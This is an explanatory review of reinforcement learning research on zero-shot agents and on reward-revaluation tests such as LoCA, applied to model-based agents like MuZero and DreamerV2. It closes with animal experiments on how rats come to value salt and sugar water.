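An agent that sees camera images can't practise reaching every state, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent whose reward for exploring is instead the variance among the predictions of five small networks added to Dreamer's world model. Each network predicts features of the next image from the current compact state and the action. The networks start with different weights, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as data accumulate.

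Suppose one feature is 1 when a lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In a new room, the five networks might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.1. If the lamp is on at random half the time, all five will eventually predict 0.5, and the variance will fall to zero. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would keep watching the lamp, because its prediction would be wrong by 0.5 every time.

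Plan2Explore trains its exploring actor in imagination, so it can head for places it expects to be unfamiliar without visiting them first. When exploration ends, the experimenters supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label its stored experience, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. It takes no further real steps before the test, which makes the test *zero-shot*.

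On 20 simulated control tasks, after 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore scored 564 on average. Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout, scored 695. An agent with the same world model but random exploration scored 342. Sekar and colleagues say that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, but this overstates the result, since its average was 81% of Dreamer's. The gap also varied by task. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, by 433 to 337, but scored only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged one walk.

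In a *few-shot* test on eight of the tasks, Plan2Explore explored for a million steps without reward and then had 150,000 steps with it. It averaged 644, against 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps. The zero-shot agent had averaged 564 on the full set of tasks but 637 on these eight, so the few-shot agent scored only slightly higher. However, it used a third as much experience as the zero-shot agent.

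### Two networks for every reward

Plan2Explore has to train a new actor for each reward. *Forward-backward representations* avoid this step. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks on experience without rewards. The forward network, f, takes a state, an action and a list of numbers, z, that stands for a task. The backward network, b, takes a state x that the agent might reach later. Each network outputs a list of numbers, and training adjusts them so that

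f(s, a, z) · b(x) ≈ M(s, a, x) / ρ(x)

As before, M is the expected number of discounted visits to x, here under the policy for task z. The share of the stored experience that consists of visits to x is ρ(x). Dividing by it allows the agent to use averages over its stored experience instead of sums over all states. Once there is a reward r, the agent calculates

z = average of r(x) × b(x) over the stored states

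In each state, it then takes the action with the highest f(s, a, z) · z, which is its estimate of the action's value.

Suppose the agent has stored equal numbers of visits to L, R, A and B in the toy maze, so ρ is ¼ for each, and each network outputs two numbers. Training might give b(A) = (2, 0), b(B) = (0, 2), and b = (0, 0) for both junctions. At S, f is (1.8, 0) for left and (0, 1.8) for right. The predicted number of visits to A after going left is therefore 1.8 × 2 × ¼ = 0.9, which is correct. With rewards of 4 at A and 2 at B, z is ¼ × 4 × (2, 0) + ¼ × 2 × (0, 2) = (2, 1), so left is worth 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 and right is worth 1.8 × 1 = 1.8. If A's reward drops to 1, z becomes (0.5, 1). Left is then worth 0.9 and right is still worth 1.8, so the agent goes right without search, replay or further training.

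Because z is an input to the forward network, the method can also pass the test with the door at L, which the ordinary successor table failed. The network trains on many random values of z, including some whose policies lead through the door, so its predictions can change as soon as C becomes the best place to go. Like the successor table, it still needs new or replayed experience after a route changes.

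Touati and Ollivier tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With long enough lists of numbers, the agent reached chosen positions about as reliably as agents trained for that purpose. It could also combine goals. Adding b for two targets sent the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting b for forbidden places made it avoid them on its way to a target. A goal-conditioned agent can't take on such tasks once its training is over.

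When the experimenter can name the target x, z is b(x), and the agent needs no examples of reward. Otherwise it needs states labelled with their rewards, and usually more than a handful. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) gave their agents 10,000 labelled states in most tests. They compared forward-backward agents with TD3, which trained on the same stored experience but with the task's rewards. Across 13 tasks in four environments, the forward-backward agents averaged 81% of TD3's score, and the best of ten versions of successor features averaged 74%. This comparison is a fair measure of how much an agent gains from knowing the reward in advance, though a high percentage means little where the data were so poor that TD3 also did badly.

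### One agent, many tasks

Researchers now call agents of this kind *behavioural foundation models*, by analogy with language models that train on text before anyone gives them a task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that produce near-optimal policies for any reward function with little or no extra computation. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) limits the claim to approximately optimal policies for "a broad family" of rewards.

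Some of these agents control humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combined forward-backward networks with a training term that keeps the agent's movements close to motion-capture recordings. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the resulting model, Motivo, can copy a motion, reach a pose or pursue a new combination of rewards without retraining. *BFM-Zero* (2025) brought these abilities to a real robot, the Unitree G1, although its training included some designed rewards. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), such models can also learn a task by imitating a few demonstrations, or adapt to it with a little practice.

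Results on standard tests are less impressive. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, compared seven zero-shot methods on ten groups of tasks. They reimplemented all the methods because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. The table shows scores for five of the groups, including those of their own simplified method, *one-step* forward-backward learning. Scores are comparable only within a row.

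| Task group | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 645 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant-like robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

No method was best on every task. Zheng and colleagues suspect that theirs did poorly on the cube because the reward appears only at the goal, so z depends on a single output of the backward network. Some of the methods that did better there learn how far apart states are, which suits that kind of task.

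The one-step version exists because the original's training is circular. The forward network's predictions depend on the policy for each z, and that policy depends on the forward network. In an environment with only three states and three actions, the original still hadn't settled on correct values after 100,000 training steps. The one-step version predicts visits only for the policy that gathered the data, then improves on that policy once. An agent that explored at random can therefore undervalue a route again, as the successor table did in the maze with the door. The one-step version still did better on average, so reliable training seems to matter more on these tasks than predictions that are right in principle.

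### What unrewarded experience can leave out

None of these methods can make up for places missing from the data. If no stored episode includes C, a reward there can't affect the average that gives z. An experimenter could enter b(C) directly, but both b(C) and the route to C would be extrapolated from other places. Touati and Ollivier say their method doesn't solve exploration and needs another way to gather varied experience. Motivo similarly performs poorly on movements on the ground, which are far from its motion-capture recordings. It also can't handle objects, because its observations cover only its own body.

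An agent trained to pursue one reward may be badly prepared when the reward changes, even if it has a world model and plenty of experience. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested whether its world model could support running backward and flipping in either direction. Dreamer's model did no better than one trained on random movements, while Plan2Explore's did well on all three tasks. Dreamer had spent its time on states that were useful for running forward, so its model was poor elsewhere.

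Even an agent that has seen every state may be unable to represent the reward. In the toy example, b is (0, 0) at L, so a reward of 3 there leaves z unchanged. With rewards of 1 at A and 2 at B, going left is worth 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, but the agent values it at 0.9 and goes right. Zheng and colleagues proved that the method can be exact for every reward only if the lists contain at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. That is 100 numbers for the 25-square maze and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With shorter lists, some rewards always lead to arbitrarily large errors in the value estimates. The proof doesn't show how common such rewards are. In Touati and Ollivier's tests, lists of about 100 numbers were enough for Ms. Pacman, but in a simple maze, lists of 25 blurred nearby places together, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

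A few well-chosen features can be better than many poor ones. On a ring of 12 places, an agent needs only two features, the sine and cosine of the angle, to reach any place. In an open room, an agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates give its exact position, but no weighted sum of them can be highest in the middle of the floor, so an agent with those features would head for a wall or a corner. Touati and colleagues found that methods that learned features by reconstructing or predicting states failed in their maze for this reason.

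Learned features can also collapse. If a network learns by predicting its own features for the next state, the easiest way to predict perfectly is to give every state the same features. Those features can't represent a reward that differs between states. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that this collapse led to poor zero-shot performance. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct made this simple method competitive with more complex ones that estimate which states the agent will visit.

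## Do deep model-based agents pass the revaluation test?

To pass a reward revaluation test, an agent with a world model must keep the model accurate everywhere and use it to revise values far from where the reward changed. Agents that learn their models with neural networks often fail to do one or the other. In published tests, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all failed in their standard form. Researchers later got PlaNet and DreamerV2 to pass, mainly by changing which past experience the agents learn from.

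### A zone with no way out

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which is based on experiments that separate planning from habit in animals and people. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and no reward anywhere else. A small zone around T1 has a one-way entrance, so an agent inside it can't leave without ending the episode. The rewards match those of the toy maze, with T1 in place of A. T1 gives 4 at first and 1 later, while T2 always gives 2. The discount factor is close to 1, so from most places the agent should go to the better end point even if it is further away.

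The original test had three phases:

1. The agent trains with T1 at 4 until its model, values and policy stop changing. Episodes start all over the environment, and the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. T1 drops to 1. Every episode now starts inside the zone, so the agent learns about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The rewards stay the same, but episodes start everywhere again. At regular intervals the experimenters switch learning off and run test episodes from an area about midway between T1 and T2.

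An ideal planner heads for T2 from the first test in phase 3. The agent's score, the LoCA regret, measures how far it falls short of this:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × (training steps between tests)

Here f is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit. If an agent fails every test episode for 1,000 steps, half of them for the next 1,000 and none after that, its regret is 1,500. The table gives results, in thousands of steps, from a small grid. Sarsa and Q-learning have no world model.

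| Method | Regret when learning the changed task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| World model with full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.8 | 0 |
| World model, updating only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |

With the lower learning rate, the planner did much worse than Sarsa when both started from scratch, yet its LoCA regret was still zero. The test therefore doesn't measure *sample efficiency* (how little experience an agent needs to learn a task), and an agent that learns quickly can still fail it.

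### From a score to a verdict

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the regret with two labels, adaptive and non-adaptive. The experimenters now test the agent in every phase and compare its average return, the total reward per episode, with the best possible. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. An agent that can't learn the first task gets neither label. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the changed task at all.

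Wan and colleagues changed the score partly because the old one depended on arbitrary choices, such as the time limit and where the test episodes started. It also didn't suit environments with random movements, where even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at T1 by accident. The most important problem was that the regret measured learning in phase 3, when the agent could again visit the whole environment and almost any agent could relearn the task. The planner that updated only the current state's value nearly passed by this measure, with a regret of 1.7, but that score doesn't show whether it had changed its policy before phase 3 began.

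### Three planners that differ in one detail

The new scoring gave a much clearer result when Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners. All three kept their models in tables, updated one stored value at each step, and moved through a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction.

| What the model predicts | Which state's value the agent updates | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
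| One step ahead | A randomly chosen state | Near the best return | Adapts |
| One step ahead | The current state | Near the best return | Fails |
| Two steps ahead | A randomly chosen state | Near the best return | Fails |

The planners learned the first task about equally fast, so a standard comparison would not have shown the difference. In phase 2, the agent is always inside the zone, so if it updates only the current state, no value outside the zone can change.

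This can leave the agent worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose moves always succeed, the discount is 0.97 and the first square inside the zone has fallen in value from 4 to 1. The three squares leading up to it still have their old values of 3.88, 3.76 and 3.65. From the nearest square, entering the zone is worth 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 and stepping back is worth 0.97 × 3.76 = 3.65, so the agent steps back. From there, the nearest square looks best again, so it returns. Learning is switched off during the test, so the agent repeats these two moves until the episode ends. Both failing planners mostly moved back and forth like this and collected nothing. Sarsa did better because it kept going to T1 and collecting 1.

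The two-step model has a different problem, because where the agent ends up after two steps depends on its policy. In phase 1, an agent that took a step toward T2 would usually turn back toward T1, so the model learns that a step toward T2 usually leaves the agent where it started. An agent planning with this model therefore finds hardly any way to reach T2, however much better T2 now looks. A successor table has the same weakness, since it also predicts where the old policy leads.

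In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, agents whose models predicted further ahead adapted less well to the change in reward. Models that predicted one, two and five steps ahead had LoCA regrets of 1.7, 24.9 and 34.8, where lower is better. When the agents learned from scratch, the order was reversed, with regrets of 43.0, 40.3 and 34.5. Choosing among these agents by sample efficiency would therefore select the one that adapted worst to the change.

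### What MuZero's model is for

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, had already set records on Atari games when van Seijen and colleagues tested it. They used Mountain Car, a simple task in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill and T2 was at the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest. MuZero's LoCA regret was between 2.2 and 6.1 thousand steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7.3 thousand for Sarsa. When the agents were trained from scratch, MuZero's best result was about the same as Sarsa's, at 12.2 thousand compared with 12.6 thousand. MuZero had therefore gained something from the first two phases that Sarsa had not, but its regret was still well above the ideal of zero.

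One possible reason is what MuZero's model learns to predict. PlaNet and Dreamer train their models to predict future observations and rewards as accurately as possible. MuZero's model predicts the reward and the agent's next internal state, which only has to support good estimates of value and good choices of action. It can leave out anything that didn't matter for those purposes during training. This saves effort while the task stays the same, but a detail that was irrelevant when T1 gave 4 may be essential once T1 gives 1. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected the parts of MuZero that depend on its current policy, by analogy with their two-step and five-step models.

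Wan and colleagues pointed to the way MuZero trains its critic. The agent replays old sequences of steps, but each ends with the value the agent calculated when it originally reached that point. In the toy maze, a stored sequence from S to L would end with L's old value, 4. Replaying it after A has dropped to 1 still gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for going left. Ordinary replay would use L's current value, 1, and correct the mistake. MuZero's replay has nearly the same effect as updating only the current state, because the targets outside the zone never change.

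Searching before each move could make up for this if the search reached T1. But reaching an end point took 80 to 120 steps in this task, and MuZero ran only 50 simulations per move. Increasing the number of simulations to 100 made little difference. Neither study changed MuZero's training targets to test whether it would then pass, so these explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

### Outdated data or forgotten places

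PlaNet has neither of these problems, since it doesn't use stored values and its model predicts one step at a time. It got no score in 2020 because it couldn't learn Mountain Car. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on an easier task, in which a two-jointed arm must move its tip onto a target and keep it there. The agents saw only small images of the arm. The researchers added a second target and made it impossible to leave the area around the first.

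PlaNet trained for 300,000 steps in phase 1 and DreamerV2 for a million. One version of each agent kept all its past experience and continued to train on it. The other cleared its memory at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Both versions of both agents failed phase 2, but for opposite reasons.

The agents that kept all their past data still had many records of T1 giving 4, so their reward predictors overestimated its reward. In a follow-up study, DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2, which is the average of equal numbers of 4s and 1s. This was higher than the other target's 2, so the agent still preferred T1. These agents also did badly in phase 3, even though they could move freely again. None of their settings reached 80% of the best possible return, and DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

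The agents that cleared their memories predicted the reward at T1 correctly but made wrong predictions about the rest of the environment. Their new data came only from the zone, and with shared weights, training on one small area can overwrite what the network learned elsewhere. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. If an agent no longer predicts the reward of 2 at T2, it has no reason to go there.

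These two failures are specific to models that generalize between states. A table of rewards has neither problem, because the agent can correct the entry for T1 without changing the one for T2. With a neural network, keeping more old data protects against forgetting but makes outdated rewards harder to correct. Wan and colleagues concluded that deep agents would not adapt until someone dealt with forgetting.

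### Forgetting only what has changed

For their own fix, Wan and colleagues modified linear Dyna, which doesn't use neural networks. It describes each state with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so learning about one state affects few others. The original version failed phase 2 in Mountain Car because it planned from artificial states that had a single active feature and didn't correspond to any real position of the cart. The modified version planned from states it had actually visited. It came close to the best return after the change, whether 0%, 30% or 50% of its actions were random.

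It needed a large memory for this, because a small one soon contained only states from the zone. The best size was 4 million states, enough to hold every step of both phases. A neural-network version of the same algorithm still failed, even when half of its training data came from rewarded steps.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found a way to make neural networks pass the test. When an ordinary replay memory is full, the agent discards its oldest step, wherever that step took place. With local forgetting, it discards the oldest step near the new one. In the earlier toy maze example, 90 old visits to A and 10 new ones left the average reward at 3.7. If the agent keeps only ten visits to each place, the new visits replace all the old ones and the average falls to 1. The agent keeps its memories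 of S, R and B because it hasn't gone back to those places.

An agent that sees images has to learn which steps happened near each other, which is obvious in a maze. The researchers first trained a network on random movements to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to states further away. The agent then compared each new state with every stored one.

The method worked with much less data than ordinary replay. In a grid with 256 combinations of position and direction, the agent stored 100 steps for each, or 25,600 steps. The best ordinary memory held 1.8 million. In Mountain Car, the totals were about 30,000 and 4.5 million. Only the agents with local forgetting finished phase 2 close to the best return. In the grid, two agents with large ordinary memories also came close for a while, but their performance fell as data from the zone displaced other data.

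The method deletes the outdated reward but can keep the images and actions around it, because PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps and deleting whole steps would leave gaps. The agent can then forget T1's old reward without forgetting how to get there. With this change, both agents came close to the best return in the arm task. DreamerV2 also came close in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes. It now predicted a reward of about 1 for T1 and still remembered T2.

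This is strong evidence that PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because of outdated and missing data, since the agents that passed differed from those that failed mainly in their memories. It doesn't show that local forgetting would be enough in more complex environments. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and random movement could explore the whole space. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that longer tasks might also require better planning, and that the distances the network had learned would become outdated if the routes changed.

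### A separate model for each region

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divided the model as well as the memory. The agent first groups states by their rewards. In LoCA this always produced three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. Each group has its own stored data and its own reward predictor. When the agent finds a reward that doesn't fit, it clears only that group's data and retrains only that predictor. It also draws equal amounts of data from every group when it updates its values, so data from the zone can't dominate the updates.

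One version used three complete models and took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another used one network with three reward outputs and needed about as much of both as the ordinary agent. In Mountain Car and the grid, both versions adapted faster than an agent with local forgetting. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with the single-network version did too.

Alver and colleagues also created two harder versions of the test. LoCA1 adds random noise to every reward. LoCA2 adds the same noise and, in phase 2, makes the agent slip 20% of the time in the zone around T1. They report a similar pattern of results in both.

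LoCA2 is less demanding than it sounds. T1 is already the worse outcome, so slipping inside the zone has almost no effect on the best choice outside it. The version of partial models that needs less computation stops updating its predictions of movement after the change, so it can't learn about the slipping, yet it still performed well. The result therefore provides little evidence about transition revaluation. Grouping states by reward also suits a test with three clearly separated levels of reward, and would be harder to apply where rewards vary gradually from place to place. The precision of the results is somewhat uncertain too, because the number of runs per curve is 10 or 20 in the captions but 5 in the lists of settings.

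### Have newer agents taken the test?

A limited search of research papers up to October 2026 found no LoCA results for DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or any other later agent. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 but don't specify which version of Dreamer they ran, and they copied its settings from the earlier work on DreamerV2. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten desirable properties for agents that learn throughout their lives, including a world model the agent continually revises. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in a single agent.

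Recent work on these agents has mostly changed how the environment behaves rather than what it rewards. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) modified DreamerV3 to detect such changes from a rise in its model's prediction error, then discard old data so that the model can fit the new conditions. This helps when the agent can gather fresh data everywhere, but in LoCA it could cause the same forgetting seen when DreamerV2 cleared its memory. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that discarding data is also harmful if the old conditions return, because the data would have been useful again.

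In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent needed around 40,000 steps to adapt when it moved from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change to the real car. It learned by driving under the new conditions, so this was ordinary relearning. The study left changes in reward to future work.

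The closest evidence on reward comes from *Adaptive World Models* (2024), where a standard Dreamer agent had trouble when the running speed that earned a reward changed. The researchers tried to fix this by giving the reward predictor more weight in training. Their agents kept acting while the target speed changed, so this wasn't a revaluation test either. DreamerV3 still trains a neural network on stored experience, so it may well have the same difficulty with old data as DreamerV2, but no published results seem to confirm this.

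### Time, warnings and exploration

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool rather than a benchmark, because it isolates one ability and tries to remove the influence of other abilities. A pass therefore doesn't mean the agent adapts quickly. In their Mountain Car experiment, phase 2 lasted 3 million steps, twice as long as phase 1. By comparison, Tolman and Gleitman's rats avoided the side associated with shock two hours after being shocked.

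The agents also get no warning that a reward has changed. Clearing the memory at the right moment is a partial hint, but it doesn't tell the agent what changed or where. If the experimenter instead told DreamerV2 that T1 now gives a reward of 1, the agent could correct the rewards in its stored experience and retrain its reward predictor on data from the whole environment, much as Plan2Explore does when it receives a new reward function. An agent that fails LoCA might still respond well to a change that someone describes to it, but none of these studies tested that.

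The one-way entrance also prevents the agents from visiting T2 in phase 2, so any change in their policy has to come from what they already know. Outside the laboratory, an agent that got less reward than it expected at T1 could try T2, which would also refresh the data it was about to forget. A failure in phase 2 therefore doesn't mean that an agent would keep choosing the worse outcome if it were free to explore. Phase 3 gives some evidence on that question. The agents that kept all their old data did badly in that phase, even though the whole environment was open to them.

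Episodes in phase 1 start all over the environment, which makes it easier for the agent to explore before the change. Even so, when the modified linear Dyna took random actions only 10% of the time in Mountain Car, it went only to T2 in most runs of phase 1, although T1 was then worth twice as much. An agent that has to find both outcomes on its own may never gather the knowledge it needs to plan.

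## How can an outcome have value before the agent has ever experienced it?

Agents in the LoCA test learned that T1 gave a smaller reward by going there and collecting it. The toy maze also has a place, C, that the agent has never entered, so it has no reward from C to store, replay or average. An animal has a similar problem with a drink it has tasted many times, but never while its body was short of what the drink contains. The value of such an outcome has to come from a rule the agent can consult, from the outcome's resemblance to others, or from circuits that existed before the agent learned anything.

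### Rules, resemblance and built-in circuits

A chess program can imagine a position that no game has ever reached and get the correct reward by using the rules to check whether it is checkmate. DeepMind's AlphaZero works this way, whereas MuZero has to learn to predict rewards from those it has received. An agent that can query its reward function still goes wrong if its world model predicts the wrong position, or if the reward function leaves out something the designer cares about. For example, if the function gives 10 for entering C and ignores the damage the door does to the robot, a perfect planner will go through the door. Brains probably can't query a reward function this way, because what an animal finds rewarding depends on its hormones, its pain receptors and the condition of several organs.

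A learned reward predictor relies on resemblance. If every room that smelled of cheese has paid well and C smells of cheese, the predictor gives C a high reward. It goes wrong when past experience never varied in the way that now matters. Suppose a rat's predictor has the form

reward = w₁ × salt + w₂ × salt × shortage

where shortage is 0 when the body has enough salt and 1 when it has too little. The correct weights are −4 and 8, so a unit of salt is worth −4 normally and +4 in a shortage. For a rat that has never been short of salt, the second term has always been zero, and its experience fits any value of w₂ equally well. If w₂ starts at 0 it stays at 0, and the predictor still gives −4 in the first shortage, however often the rat has tasted salt before.

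Evolution can give salt value before an animal has ever tasted it, through a circuit that makes salt attractive whenever the body runs short. Such a circuit responds to a signal, usually a taste, and it goes wrong when the signal and the benefit don't occur together. For example, lithium chloride is used to make rats sick in outcome devaluation experiments, but Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* that salt-deprived rats like it as much as ordinary salt. This is probably because the taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium.

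### From disgust to attraction overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats have such a circuit and whether it can change their response to a cue as well as to the taste. Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall with a certain sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow. The water came through a tube into the mouth because rats won't normally drink it. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Nothing the rats did, including pressing a lever, affected the squirts.

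The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, and to approach and nibble the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a salt shortage, and the next day presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them.

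The rats' behaviour toward the other two levers hardly changed, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats mostly reacted to the salt as they would to a pleasant taste. The experimenters tested the levers again after the rats' salt levels had recovered. The salt lever had lost much of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the shortage.

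Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why salt suits this test better than food. Every rat has eaten until nearly full, so it may already have learned what food is like in that state, but a laboratory rat has never experienced a severe salt shortage. A learned predictor could in principle have generalised from the slight shortages the rat may have had and the small amount of salt in its ordinary food, though mildly salty food is very different from a squirt that had been disgusting at least 50 times. Robinson and Berridge mention another possibility, that experience with the sugar lever had made the rats readier to treat any metal lever as attractive. This might explain why they gnawed the lever, but not why they chose the salt lever and ignored the control.

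### Rats that had to taste it first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite result. Their rats were hungry when they learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them anything to drink.

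Other rats had earlier sessions with no lever or chain, in which sugar water and pellets appeared from time to time. Rats that had these sessions while hungry also showed no preference in the test. Those that had them while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty (this is called *incentive learning*), and they could combine this with what they later learned about how to get it.

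| | Salt cue | Sugar-water lever |
|---|---|---|
| What the rats learned | A lever appears, then salt water arrives whatever they do | Pressing a lever gives sugar water; pulling a chain gives pellets |
| State during training | Enough salt | Hungry |
| State during the test | Severely short of salt for the first time | Thirsty |
| Comparison | The same rats' response to a sugar lever and to a lever that predicted nothing | Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty, and rats that had drunk it only while hungry |
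| Liquid or food in the test | None | None |
| Result | The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance | Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever |

The same thing happens when an animal stops needing something. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. One group then ate its fill. When the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it gave food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials, because they had tasted the food while full and learned that it wasn't worth having.

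Balleine also measured a second action in that experiment. After pressing the lever, a rat had to walk to a feeding tray and push open a flap to get the food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap therefore needed no incentive learning, even though it was part of the same sequence as pressing the lever and led to the same food.

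The need for incentive learning also depends on what a rat has already drunk. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats preferred the lever at once. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weak solution and suggested that it tastes much like plain water, which every rat has drunk while thirsty. If so, a learned predictor had generalised from water to the weak solution but not to the strong one.

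### Shifting a stored value

*Incentive salience* is a cue's power to attract an animal and make it want the reward that the cue predicts. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra, who proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the attraction of the rewards they predict, and Frederick Toates, who added in the 1980s that the attraction depends on the animal's bodily state. The theory separates this attraction, called "wanting", from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself.

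Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. They start from an ordinary TD value and add a number κ (kappa) for the state of the body and brain:

attraction of the cue = f(r, κ) + γ × V(next state)

Here f is either κ × r or r + log κ. When κ is 1, both versions reduce to the ordinary TD value. Hunger or a drug can raise κ, and a full stomach can lower it. Because κ is always positive, multiplying by it can make a cue more or less attractive but can't make a repulsive cue attractive, so modeling the salt experiment requires the version that adds log κ. In the team's simulation, an unpleasant cue settles at a value of −1.3. If log is the natural logarithm, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7, and its value is +1.3 when κ is 13.5.

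The model reproduces the sudden change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. Dayan and Berridge make this criticism, although Berridge helped develop the model. The κ for salt has to affect the salt lever but not the other two, which is possible only if the brain has stored a link between that lever and salt. A stored value of −1.3 doesn't contain that link, since a lever that predicted a mild shock might have the same value.

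The model also doesn't cover the sugar-water lever, because Zhang and colleagues limit it to cues and assume that habits and planned actions depend on other processes. If thirst raised κ for everything connected with sugar water, the rats should have preferred the lever immediately. More broadly, the model is used to explain addiction, which involves another fault in built-in circuitry. Repeated drug use may permanently raise the brain's response to drug cues, so that a person craves a drug without expecting to enjoy it.

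### Predicting the taste instead of its value

Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt lever made the rats expect a particular taste, separately from how good or bad that taste had been. A critic that stored only values would have kept the rats away from the lever. An expectation of saltiness can change in value when the body changes, and it affects only the cue that predicts salt. They call this *model-based Pavlovian* learning. "Pavlovian" means the animal responds to a cue whether or not the response achieves anything, as when a rat gnaws a lever that isn't salty and has never delivered salt.

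Predicting the taste of salt doesn't explain why an animal short of salt would value it, since every memory of that taste was bad. One possibility, which goes back to Pavlov, is that the cue activates some of the same sensory areas as the taste, so circuits built to respond to salt during a shortage also respond to the cue. This wouldn't require much planning ability, and in a 1982 study, rats without a neocortex could still change their response to salt cues when they became short of salt. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody had yet worked out a complete algorithm.

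People's responses to cues can also change without new experience. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, participants startled more at a cue as soon as they heard that strong shocks would return, or when the experimenters reattached the shock electrode. Their responses to a safe cue also increased, so part of the effect may have been general nervousness. The salt result is more specific, because the control lever stayed unattractive.

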